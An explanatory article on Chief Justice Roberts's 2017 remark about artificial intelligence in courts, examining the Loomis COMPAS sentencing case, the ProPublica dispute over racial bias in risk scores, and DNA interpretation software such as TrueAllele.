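# John Roberts's 2017 remark that artificial intelligence was already in the courtroom

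## What did Roberts say at Rensselaer, and was he talking about the Loomis case?

On 11 April 2017, John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, took questions at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, a science and engineering university in Troy, New York. Shirley Ann Jackson, the university's president, asked him whether he could foresee a day when "smart machines, driven with artificial intelligences" would "assist with courtroom fact-finding or, more controversially even, judicial decision-making". "It's a day that's here," Roberts replied, adding that it was causing "a significant strain on how the judiciary goes about doing things".

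The exchange became widely known on 1 May, when the New York Times published an article that opened with it. Adam Liptak, the paper's Supreme Court correspondent, wrote in *Sent to prison by secret algorithm* (2017) that Roberts "may have been thinking about" Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man serving six years in prison. The judge who sentenced Loomis had consulted a score from a commercial computer program, and Loomis was asking the Supreme Court to hear his case. Lawyers, judges and technology writers have repeated Roberts's remark ever since, often linking it to Loomis.

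Jackson's question combined fact-finding with judicial decision-making. Fact-finding means deciding from the evidence what is true, which a jury does in some trials and a judge in others. Judicial decision-making here means applying the law to those facts, and using whatever discretion the law leaves, to reach a ruling or a sentence. In a burglary trial, whether the defendant climbed through the window is a question of fact, while the length of a convicted burglar's sentence is for the judge to decide. The program in Loomis's case, COMPAS, produces a risk assessment, a statistical estimate of how likely people with a given record and traits are to commit another crime or miss a court date. The judge had this assessment when choosing a sentence, so it belongs with judicial decision-making.

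Roberts's reply, "It's a day that's here", leaves unclear whether he meant machines that help a court establish what happened or machines that help a judge rule. Jackson had joined the two with "or", so he could fairly have said yes if only one were true. The second would be a more significant thing for a chief justice to acknowledge, and Jackson had described it as more controversial. The rest of his sentence doesn't settle the question, since either development could strain the judiciary. Jackson asked about machines that "assist", and nothing in the exchange shows Roberts agreeing that machines decide cases.

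*Adjudication by Algorithm* (Piovesan and Ntiri, 2018), an article in the Canadian legal periodical The Advocates' Journal, quotes a longer version of the reply. After the sentence about strain and an ellipsis, Roberts says that "the impact of technology has been across the board" and that the courts "haven't yet really absorbed how it's going to change the way we do business". By this point he is talking about technology in general rather than smart machines, and he sounds like someone describing an institution that has not caught up. The longer version sounds rather less like an announcement about artificial intelligence than its first five words do alone.

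The ellipsis may stand for a few words or for several sentences. Roberts could have given an example there, or Jackson could have asked another question. None of the later articles that quote the reply includes the omitted words, but recordings of the conversation survive. Rensselaer had put a video on YouTube by the following day, as the legal news blog How Appealing (2017) noted, and the Albany public radio station WAMC posted audio in two parts. Piovesan and Ntiri probably worked from the video, since their footnote gives its title. The link beside the title, however, leads to an announcement that Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (2017) published on 22 March, almost three weeks before Roberts spoke.

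### The event and the first reports

Roberts and Jackson already knew each other from the Smithsonian Institution's board of regents, where the chief justice has a seat by virtue of his office and Jackson had been vice chair. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute put the audience at about 900, while a wire report from Troy carried by the Canadian site iNFOnews put it at about 1,200. According to the university's account of the day, Roberts also made surprise visits to two classes, one of them an introduction to algorithms.

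Roberts began with a slide talk. He told the audience that he had never before spoken at a university devoted to science and technology, so he would go through his 16 predecessors as chief justice and their very few connections to science. The student newspaper, The Polytechnic, recorded some of them. One was that Melville Fuller looked like Mark Twain, who looked like Albert Einstein. A more serious one was that Charles Evans Hughes had searched for a treatment for his daughter's diabetes and found a doctor in Canada who could help her. Roberts said his own connection to science was being there that day.

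Roberts then talked with Jackson for an hour and took questions from students. The topics included the justice he most admired (John Marshall), the politics of confirming new justices, life tenure, race, how to lead colleagues who also hold their jobs for life, and technology. Rensselaer reported only that Roberts called technology in the courtroom "a tremendous revolution". The radio reporter Dave Lucas, in *Chief Justice Roberts Speaks At RPI*, reported that Roberts named modern recording techniques and DNA sampling as examples of technology's effect on everyday life and legal processes. Jackson then asked about televising the Supreme Court's hearings, which Roberts opposed.

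Neither of those two examples involves a machine that advises a judge. A recording and a DNA sample are evidence, and they help a court settle what happened. If Roberts gave them as part of his reply to the question about smart machines, he was thinking mainly of its first half, and only loosely, since neither has to involve artificial intelligence. Lucas does not report that question, however, so the examples may come from a different moment in the conversation.

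Press coverage of the talk focused on Roberts's answer to a different question. Neil Gorsuch had taken the judicial oath the day before, after Senate Republicans changed the chamber's rules to get his nomination past Democratic opposition, and Jackson asked Roberts about the damage such fights might do. He answered that partisan hostility over nominees was a "real danger" to the courts. The Washington Post put that phrase in its headline, and the Times Union of Albany led with his insistence that the Court is not partisan. The headlines that How Appealing collected the next morning do not mention artificial intelligence, and neither does the text of the wire report or the student newspaper's article. The ABA Journal's summary for lawyers, *Chief justice says partisan confirmation battles create 'real danger' for Supreme Court*, also omits it, though it covers cameras, life tenure and diversity.

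### How the remark became known

Liptak saw more in the remark. He called Jackson's question startling, "with overtones of science fiction", and Roberts's answer more surprising still. After quoting the first sentence of the answer, he turned directly to Loomis, and most of the article is about that case: the secret formula behind the score, the complaint that its secrecy denied Loomis due process (the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the state takes away a person's liberty), and the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision against him. Liptak inferred that Roberts had the case in mind, using "may" to mark the inference and citing no source for it. He left out the part about technology "across the board".

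Later accounts repeated both the inference and the shortened quotation, and used stronger wording around them. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Chief Justice Roberts comments on courts' use of artificial intelligence* (2017), a May post, linked to Liptak's article. Its full headline ends with the words "to decide cases", although Jackson had asked about assistance.

Two weeks after the Times article, the magazine Discover published *Are We Ready for Robot Judges?* by Christopher Markou, then at the University of Cambridge. Markou (2017) kept Liptak's caution, writing that Roberts "might have been referring to" Loomis. But he used Roberts's remark to support a worry that machines might already be determining guilt or innocence in court. The Loomis case cannot illustrate that worry, because Loomis had pleaded guilty and the software was used at sentencing.

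An article in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American association of computer scientists, opened with the exchange and added that the answer "startled the audience", a detail absent from the reports of people who covered the event. Liptak had called the answer surprising, but he was giving his own judgement rather than describing the audience's reaction. The article also said that the program had recommended a length for Loomis's sentence, whereas Liptak had described a set of bar charts showing the risk that Loomis would commit more crimes.

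The quotation also reached judges. The Australian law professor Tania Sourdin quoted it in a 2018 law review article, *Judge v robot?*, as a sign of concern among senior judges about artificial intelligence, and gave Liptak as the source. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales later reprinted the article for the state's judges. In the United States, the law professor Gary Marchant put the same two sentences, question and answer, near the start of *RoboLaw*, a slide talk that a federal court in Missouri hosts on its website. Sourdin, Marchant, Markou and the computer scientists' magazine all ended the quotation at the word "things", so their readers would have no reason to suspect that Roberts went on to speak about technology in general.

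### Was Loomis the case he had in mind?

The best evidence for Liptak's guess is the timing. When Roberts spoke, Loomis had already filed a petition for certiorari, a request that the Supreme Court hear a case. Roberts told the Rensselaer audience that the Court receives about 8,500 petitions a year and hears about 75 of them, mainly to settle questions on which lower courts disagree. When the Court denies a petition, the lower court's decision stands, but the denial is not a ruling on whether that decision was right.

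Most petitions fail without much notice, but the justices had already given this one some attention. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket (2016) shows that Loomis filed on 5 October 2016 and that Wisconsin at first waived its right to respond. The Court asked the state for a response anyway. The petition went to the justices' private conference of 3 March 2017, and on 6 March the Court invited the Acting Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, to give the government's view. Liptak read this as a sign that the case intrigued the justices. Roberts spoke at Rensselaer five weeks later, before the government filed its brief on 23 May. The Court denied the petition on 26 June.

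On the day of the talk, Roberts's court was waiting for advice it had requested on the Loomis petition, which concerned a prison sentence and a piece of software. It is hard to believe that he had forgotten the case, and the question he was asked, about smart machines and judicial decision-making, described it rather well. This is good reason to think that he knew of an example, but weaker reason to think that the example prompted his answer, since a chief justice would have known of many other ways in which technology was changing the courts.

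His recorded words suggest that he meant those other ways. Roberts named no case in any printed version of the reply. He spoke of technology "across the board", and the examples Lucas reported were recordings and DNA. He also spoke of "the judiciary" and of how "we" do business, which fits the federal courts he heads at least as well as a trial court in Wisconsin. When he discussed technology again in New Zealand that July, his example was the effect of smartphones on privacy rulings, according to the National Constitution Center's *Chief Justice Roberts opines on technology, politics and the Supreme Court* (2017).

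Roberts did not name Loomis, but that is very weak evidence that he wasn't thinking of the case. By long convention, American judges do not discuss cases that are still before them, and the code of conduct for the lower federal courts forbids public comment on the merits of a pending matter. Even if Roberts had Loomis in mind, he almost certainly would not have named it.

The convention against commenting on pending cases could also explain why Roberts moved to generalities. A judge who has just said something close to a pending case has good reason to broaden the answer, as Roberts did with "across the board". But his blunt opening, "It's a day that's here", is slight evidence that he was not thinking of Loomis, because a cautious judge with the case in mind might have avoided it. The reported examples are better evidence than his silence about the case because they show what he chose to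 talk about, but it is uncertain where they came in the conversation.

Liptak's "may" therefore seems about right, and later versions that drop it when linking the quotation to the case overstate the connection. Writers who repeated the guess did not point out that it affects which half of the question Roberts was answering. A sentencing score helps with judicial decision-making, so if Roberts meant Loomis, he was saying yes to the half that Jackson had called more controversial, and his answer is no evidence that machines were helping courts to find facts. If he meant recordings and DNA, he was talking about fact-finding, and the case that made the remark famous has little to do with it.

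## What part did a COMPAS score play in Eric Loomis's sentence, and what did the courts decide?

Judge Scott Horne of La Crosse County, Wisconsin, cited a high COMPAS score as one of several reasons for sending Eric Loomis to prison in August 2013. Horne later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. That statement allowed the higher courts to treat the score as a minor part of the case when Loomis appealed.

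### How COMPAS produces a score

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments decide where to place offenders, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer.

Staff first collect information from a person's criminal file and an interview. ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, reported in its 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* that the full set has 137 questions. They cover previous arrests, friends who take drugs, fights at school and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. Most of the answers go into a separate assessment of needs such as housing and employment. Northpointe objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* to a 2018 journal article that treated all 137 as inputs to the risk score.

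The software then produces three bars, one each for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. Recidivism means committing a new offence after an earlier arrest or conviction. Each bar runs from one to ten, where one to four is low risk, five to seven is medium and eight to ten is high. A nine means that the person ranks high against a comparison group, not that they have a 90% chance of reoffending.

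Northpointe treats the way it turns answers into bars as a trade secret. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) says the program calculates the violence score by multiplying each item, such as age, by a weight and adding the results. The company has not published how it calculates the weights. The list of items is also uncertain. Loomis's expert witness testified that the recidivism and violence bars use only current age, age at first offence and criminal history. Northpointe's guide for practitioners adds criminal associates and substance abuse, and the company told ProPublica that education and employment count too.

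Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history. The answers showed 12 previous arrests, four new charges or arrests while on probation, and five or more returns to custody while on parole. All three of his risk scores were high.

### The charges and the sentence

The case began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse on 11 February 2013. Prosecutors said Loomis was the driver, while Loomis said he drove the car only after the shooting. They charged him with five offences, including recklessly endangering safety and illegal possession of a firearm. On 24 May he pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (2016), no contest to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which allowed the judge to consider them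 at sentencing.

Horne did so. He did not believe Loomis's account and sentenced him on the basis that he had at least been in the car during the shooting. This was the main disputed fact in the case, and Horne settled it by weighing the two sides' versions, without using COMPAS.

Judge Horne received the COMPAS scores, shown as bars, in the presentence report, a background report on the defendant that a judge gets before sentencing. It included a warning to judges not to use risk scores to set "the severity of the sentence" or to choose between prison and probation. At the hearing on 12 August, the prosecutor still cited the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. Horne told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "at high risk to the community". He said he was ruling out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment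 tools all suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend".

Horne sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision, Wisconsin's name for supervised release. Loomis received two years of each for fleeing the officer, and four years in prison and three on supervision for taking the car. ProPublica reported a different total, eight and a half years, and the state's brief gave sixteen and a half, apparently because the brief included a sentence from a separate 2012 case.

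Ruling out probation meant prison in practice, so Horne seems to have used the score in a way the presentence report had warned against. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In January 2015 his expert, the forensic psychologist David Thompson, told Horne that COMPAS had not been designed for such decisions and that judges could easily overestimate a person's risk by looking at its bar charts. Horne refused to grant a new hearing, saying he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own view and that without it "the sentence would have been exactly the same".

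Horne gave this account of his reasoning 17 months later, in answer to a challenge to his decision. He may not have known how much three high COMPAS scores had strengthened an impression he already had. The *Brief of Defendant-Appellant* (2015) by Community Justice, Inc., the legal office that represented Loomis, points out that the Wisconsin Court of Appeals had described Horne as relying on the scores. Still, they probably made little difference to the outcome. Horne's other reasons were substantial, and Loomis's lawyer conceded in the state's highest court that he would not be challenging the sentence if Horne had never mentioned COMPAS.

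Another Wisconsin case from the same year is better evidence that a score could lengthen a sentence. ProPublica reported that Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, had a plea deal, and the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. Judge James Babler looked at Zilly's COMPAS scores, called them "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. On appeal, Tim Brennan, one of Northpointe's founders, testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing. Babler then cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that term without COMPAS.

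### Loomis's arguments and the Wisconsin court's answers

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against Loomis, with no dissents, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* on 13 July 2016. He had argued that using the score violated due process because the method was secret, the score described a group rather than him, and it took account of his gender.

Loomis based his secrecy argument on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court threw out a death sentence because the judge had used parts of a presentence report that the defence never saw. He said a COMPAS score was similar because he could see the result but not how the program had reached it. The Wisconsin justices replied that Loomis had received the same report as Horne, could check the 21 answers, and could argue that other evidence showed the score was wrong.

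That is a good answer to complaints about wrong inputs but a weaker one to complaints about the formula. If the program gives too much weight to a person's age at first arrest, for example, checking the age will not reveal the problem.

Thompson, who made the argument about groups, compared COMPAS with car insurance. Insurers treat teenage boys with poor grades as a risky group, whatever any one boy is like. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, and that a sentence based mainly on a score would raise due process problems. But it thought a score considered with other evidence gave the judge fuller information. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10% of cases, and the justices expected judges to use similar discretion.

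Loomis and the state disagreed about how the program used gender. Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said that it ranked each person against others of the same gender, which could lower a man's score. The justices did not resolve this. They reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so taking account of gender makes the predictions more accurate, and that in any case Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his gender. Loomis had cited a 1976 US Supreme Court decision that struck down different drinking ages for men and women despite statistics on drunk driving, but that case was decided under the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which he had not invoked.

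The court then set rules for future cases. Judges may use a COMPAS score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, or as the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

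These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who concludes that an offender can't live safely in the community will usually send that offender to prison, so a permitted use of the score can lead directly to a forbidden one. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the distinction in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. Judges must still work out, alone and after the fact, whether they considered the score or relied on it.

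### Can written warnings make up for a secret method?

The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry five warnings:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the program weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores draw on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates a disproportionate share of minority offenders as high risk.
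- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments' decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The justices justified the warnings by arguing that a judge who knows a tool's limits can give its score the right weight and so avoid violating due process. Horne had not seen most of these warnings when he sentenced Loomis. The court decided this did no harm because he had given the score "little or no weight".

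The warnings about group data and about the tool's purpose probably do help, because they make a score's limits clear to a judge. The one about secrecy is much less useful. A judge who reads that the weights are unknown cannot tell whether to discount the score slightly or ignore it, and the warning doesn't help the defendant test it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but her colleagues turned the offer down. "The court needed all the help it could get," she wrote. She would have required judges to discuss a tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

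The court in effect protected defendants against a secret method by limiting how judges could use the score. If other reasons fully support the sentence, an error in the formula should not change it. This protection works only if judges follow the rule, and the Zilly case shows how much a score could influence a sentence before the rule existed.

### The US Supreme Court declines the case

Loomis took the secrecy and gender arguments to the US Supreme Court and added race in his petition, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*. On 6 March 2017, the Court asked for the federal government's opinion. *SCOTUS asks U.S. Solicitor General*, a post on the Wisconsin public defender's blog, On Point, took this unusual request to mean that at least four justices were interested, which is the number needed to take a case.

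The federal Department of Justice replied on 23 May in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*. Jeffrey Wall, the Acting Solicitor General, called the constitutional questions novel and said they might deserve the Court's attention in a future case, but he urged the justices to turn this one down. Wall argued that Loomis had been able to check the facts behind his score and that Horne had not based the sentence on it. He noted that only one other state's highest court, Indiana's, had considered a similar question, and it had reached a similar answer. He added that any error was probably harmless, given what Horne had said, and that Loomis had told the Wisconsin court that the issue of race was not before it.

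Wall conceded more on secrecy than the Wisconsin justices had. He wrote that an undisclosed method might rest on a flawed statistical approach that a defendant "cannot effectively counter through other types of evidence". In his view, a secret tool might violate due process if the defendant could not see the facts that went into it, or if the score set a presumptive prison term. He noted that Ohio, Indiana and Missouri had avoided the problem by developing tools with published variables and weights. Publishing them is a more direct remedy than a warning, because it lets the defence examine the method itself.

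The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case on 26 June. It gave no reasons in its one-line order, *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2017). The Court does not appear to have taken a case about a secret risk score at sentencing since then, so Wall's questions remain open nationally.

Wisconsin still uses COMPAS. In a report for the 2025 fiscal year, the state's Department of Corrections says it uses the program from intake onwards to estimate the risk of reoffending, choose programmes and plan supervision, which is close to what Northpointe designed it for. It is less clear how often Wisconsin judges now see the scores before sentencing. At least one of the court's five warnings may have started to go out of date before the court wrote it. In January 2016 the department had sent its staff a notice headed *COMPAS Wisconsin norming*. Norming means choosing the population against which the program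 ranks people, which is different from checking whether its predictions come true.

### The dispute over race

The warning about minority offenders drew partly on ProPublica's investigation, published seven weeks before the ruling. Race was never an issue in Loomis's state appeal, but the investigation made COMPAS the standard example in arguments about biased algorithms.

The reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They explained their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. To compare errors, they used 7,214 defendants whose records they could follow for two years. They counted a medium or high score as a high-risk label, and a new arrest as reoffending.

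| Broward County defendants | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled high risk (predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the program was biased against black defendants. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally" rejected that conclusion and pointed to the kind of comparison in the last row. Similar shares of the people labeled high-risk in each group went on to reoffend, so the label meant much the same thing for both.

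*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that both sets of figures are correct because the groups had different rates of reoffending. In an invented example, two groups have 1,000 people each, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B reoffend. A tool catches 60% of the reoffenders in each group, so it correctly labels 300 people in A and 180 in B as high risk. If 60% of its high-risk labels are correct in each group, it must have given out 500 labels in A and 300 in B, so 200 labels in A and 120 in B were wrong.

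The tool gave a high-risk label to 200 of the 500 people in group A who did not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In group B, it gave that label to 120 of the 700 who did not reoffend, or about 17%. The tool is equally good at catching reoffenders in both groups, and its labels are equally reliable, yet a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B.

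In general, if *p* is the share of a group who reoffend, *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool catches and *v* its predictive value, then:

false positive rate = *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

With *c* and *v* fixed, the false positive rate has to rise with *p*, unless the tool has no false positives or flags no reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, police arrested 51% of the black defendants again within two years and 39% of the white defendants. By the formula, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders, 72% against 52%. That gap is also expected when one group's scores are higher overall.

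The arithmetic shows that unequal false positive rates don't prove that a tool treats the races differently, but it doesn't show that the tool is fair. A judge reading a score has reason to care about predictive value, while a defendant who would not have reoffended has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Also, *p* measures arrests, not crimes. If police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the difference in recorded reoffending is partly a difference in policing, and a tool that predicts it accurately can still be unjust.

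Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue this last point further in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*. Using methods meant to separate cause from correlation, they found that the Broward records were racially biased and that models such as COMPAS made the bias worse. They also argue that correcting for the bias need not make predictions less accurate, because accuracy at predicting arrests was the wrong target. Their study is the strongest recent evidence on ProPublica's side, and it does not depend on comparing false positive rates.

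Predictions of violence are also often wrong because violence is rare. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports false positive rates of 14.2% for black and 4.9% for white defendants on the COMPAS violence score. In Broward, where about 17% of defendants counted as violent reoffenders, 47% of the high-risk labels were right. ProPublica's figure was 20%, probably because it also counted medium scores. If 5% of defendants reoffended violently, which the paper treats as more typical before trial, about 18% of the high-risk labels would be right.

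All of this evidence comes from pretrial scores in one Florida county in 2013 and 2014. It is good evidence of how such tools make mistakes, but it can't establish how accurate COMPAS was for people sentenced in Wisconsin or whether Loomis's score was right.

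## Were machines already helping courts find facts in 2017, and are they now?

Machines were already helping American courts find facts when Roberts spoke, though COMPAS is a poor example. Better examples are the programs that crime laboratories were using to interpret DNA samples too faint or too mixed for human analysts to read.

A program can do three jobs in a court. It can help find facts by producing evidence about a past event, such as whose DNA is on a gun. It can contribute to judicial decision-making by recommending a ruling, or in principle by making one. It can also predict what a person will do. Predictions are harder to place in either category, which is why people can disagree about how to classify COMPAS.

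All three kinds of program were in use by 2017. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), an opinion piece published while the Loomis petition was pending, listed sensors that report gunshots and software that evaluates fingerprints, faces and DNA, alongside risk assessments for bail, sentencing and parole.

### How DNA software helps to prove a fact

On 16 April 2017, five days after Roberts's visit to Rensselaer, two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara within a few blocks and found two handguns and a ski mask nearby. A laboratory using traditional methods matched Pickett to DNA on the mask, but the samples from the guns were not good enough for those methods. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a Pittsburgh company whose program, TrueAllele, identified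 Pickett as a source of DNA on one of the guns and on the mask. It did not identify Ferrara in any sample. This account comes from *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division.

In traditional analysis, a laboratory copies chosen stretches of DNA and measures their lengths. Everyone has two variants of each stretch, one from each parent, so a clean sample from one person shows at most two lengths at each place, and an analyst can compare the list with a suspect's. A mixture from three people can show up to six. Contributors may share variants, and in a very small sample some variants fail to appear while stray ones turn up. TrueAllele uses a mathematical model of these effects to calculate how well the measurements fit different explanations. It reports a likelihood ratio:

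likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the defendant contributed ÷ probability of the same data if an unrelated person contributed instead

Suppose the DNA data from a gun would arise 10% of the time if the defendant had contributed and 0.01% if a stranger had. The ratio is 1,000. The odds that the DNA is the defendant's also depend on the other evidence, so they are not necessarily 1,000 to 1. If 10,000 other people could equally well have touched the gun, the defendant starts at odds of 1 to 10,000. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 1 to 10, or a chance of about 9%. If only ten other people could have touched it, the same ratio gives odds of 100 to 1, or a chance of about 99%.

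The New Jersey judges blurred this distinction. They described the ratio as comparing the probability that the defendant contributed with the probability that someone else did, but a court can make that comparison only after adding the other evidence. A jury could make the same mistake that these three appeal judges made in an opinion about the software.

The number also depends on who runs the program. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024) concluded in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review for the US government's measurement institute, NIST, that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because analysts choose different assumptions, models and procedures. Studies over two decades had found that laboratories can reach widely different results from the same mixture. The reviewers still called this kind of software the best available tool for mixtures, provided the laboratory has tested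 it on known samples about as complex as the one in the case.

Even a reliable ratio gives a jury only part of what it needs to know. People constantly shed DNA and carry other people's DNA from one surface to another, so a high ratio for Pickett is evidence that his DNA was on the revolver, but much weaker evidence that he fired it. The ratio assists with fact-finding in the sense Jackson asked about, and the jury still has to decide whether he fired the gun.

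### The fight over TrueAllele's source code

Cybergenetics treats TrueAllele's source code as a trade secret. The New York Times piece described the case of Billy Ray Johnson, whom a California court sentenced to life without parole for burglaries and sexual assaults that he says he did not commit. Johnson's lawyer offered to sign an order protecting the code, but the court refused to make the company disclose it. In 2015 a California appeals court had upheld the same secrecy in *People v. Chubbs*, probably the first such ruling in an American criminal case. By the time Roberts spoke, defendants were already making Loomis's complaint about secret software when courts were deciding guilt, and mostly losing.

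Pickett did better in February 2021, when the appellate judges ruled that a defendant who shows a particular need for the code must get it, along with records of testing and bugs, under a protective order. Cybergenetics had offered his expert a supervised look at the code, on video. The expert could take only handwritten notes, and any breach would bring an automatic $1 million penalty. The company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, said the code ran to about 170,000 lines and would take one person eight and a half years to read. The judges reasoned that trade secrecy exists to stop competitors from stealing, and that nobody outside Cybergenetics had ever checked whether the code did what the published method described.

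The judges relied heavily on the examples of two rival programs, writing that code reviews had exposed serious faults in New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and errors in a commercial program called STRmix. Cybergenetics reported that New Jersey's prosecutors asked the judges to reconsider, arguing that testing, not code review, had uncovered those problems. The maker of STRmix also objected, saying in a statement on the case that some of what the outside briefs told the judges about its software was wrong (STRmix, 2021).

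Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but if testing catches the errors that matter, a defendant does need good test results more than 170,000 lines of code. The best reply came from Upturn, a technology policy group that filed a brief supporting Pickett. It said the version of TrueAllele used in his case was newer than every test the prosecutors cited. Those tests could not reveal errors introduced later, and Perlin or his employees had taken part in the studies. New, independent testing would answer much of the objection, but until someone does it, the case for opening the code is strong.

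### Sorting documents and recommending bail

In large civil lawsuits, software was helping at an earlier stage. Each side must hand over relevant documents, and there may be millions. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark a sample as relevant or irrelevant, and the program learns from their choices and ranks the rest. The lawyers then check its work on further samples. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved the method in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a discrimination suit involving about three million emails. In 2015 Peck wrote that courts would plainly allow it when the side producing the documents wanted to use it.

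Technology-assisted review helps with fact-finding indirectly, by affecting which documents anyone reads. Lawyers use it, rather than the judge or jury. It doesn't determine what happened, but a jury will never see an email that the program wrongly ranks near the bottom.

A few courts also had programs whose results led to a recommended ruling. New Jersey largely replaced cash bail in January 2017, and its pretrial staff began using a computer-generated risk score and a grid to recommend how closely to supervise a defendant, or to recommend against release. Judges could depart from the recommendation. This system fits the more controversial half of Jackson's question better than COMPAS does, because a COMPAS report in Wisconsin did not recommend a sentence.

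### Was Loomis's score a finding of fact?

One view is that a risk score has nothing to do with fact-finding because it concerns the future and, as the Wisconsin justices accepted, describes how people with similar records behave. Even a court that knew everything Loomis had done would not know what he would do next.

The opposing view starts from Judge Horne's words at sentencing. "At high risk to the community" is a statement about one man, and it counted against Loomis as a fact would. The New York Times piece describes a similar case in New York, where a parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, because of a high COMPAS score. To Rodríguez, the score was a claim about him that he had to disprove. He found a mistake in one of the inputs, but without the weights he could not show how much it mattered.

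Courts already make findings about the future. To detain a defendant before trial as dangerous, a federal judge must find that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public, and Texas juries in death penalty cases decide whether the defendant will probably be violent again. The argument about groups is not decisive either, because DNA evidence also relies on group data. Its likelihood ratio depends on how common each variant is in a population.

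A better distinction is whether there is already a truth to find. Pickett's DNA either was or was not on the revolver when the laboratory swabbed it. When Horne sentenced Loomis, nothing had yet happened to make a forecast of new crimes right or wrong, and sending him to prison changed the conditions the forecast was about. A score can therefore be evidence for a judge's finding of dangerousness, but that is different from deciding who did what in the shooting, and Horne did not use COMPAS for that.

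### Does statistical scoring count as artificial intelligence?

COMPAS may not count as artificial intelligence, which is what Jackson had asked about. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied about 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and gave each man one point for every favourable factor in his record, out of 21. Men with many points seldom broke parole, while most of those with very few did. Illinois was soon using such scores, which a clerk could work out by hand, in parole decisions. COMPAS uses more elaborate inputs, but its violence score is still a weighted sum.

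In a 2020 law, Congress defined artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by humans. COMPAS meets that definition, and Burgess's table would too if it were put in a spreadsheet. If the term requires a program that learns from examples, technology-assisted review fits best among the 2017 tools, although it was the furthest from deciding any fact. TrueAllele is somewhere in between because it draws complicated inferences, but from a model its designers specified.

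Roberts's remark, "It's a day that's here," is therefore easiest to defend as a statement about software in general. Under narrower definitions of artificial intelligence, fewer of the courtroom tools of 2017 support it. A defendant has the same reason to want a secret formula checked whether it is a simple sum or a neural network.

### The proposed federal rule on machine evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling an expert witness to show that the testimony rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who uses software has to defend the software as well. But a party might offer a program's output without any expert, for instance through a technician who ran a facial recognition search but doesn't know how the software works. In an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the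 law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

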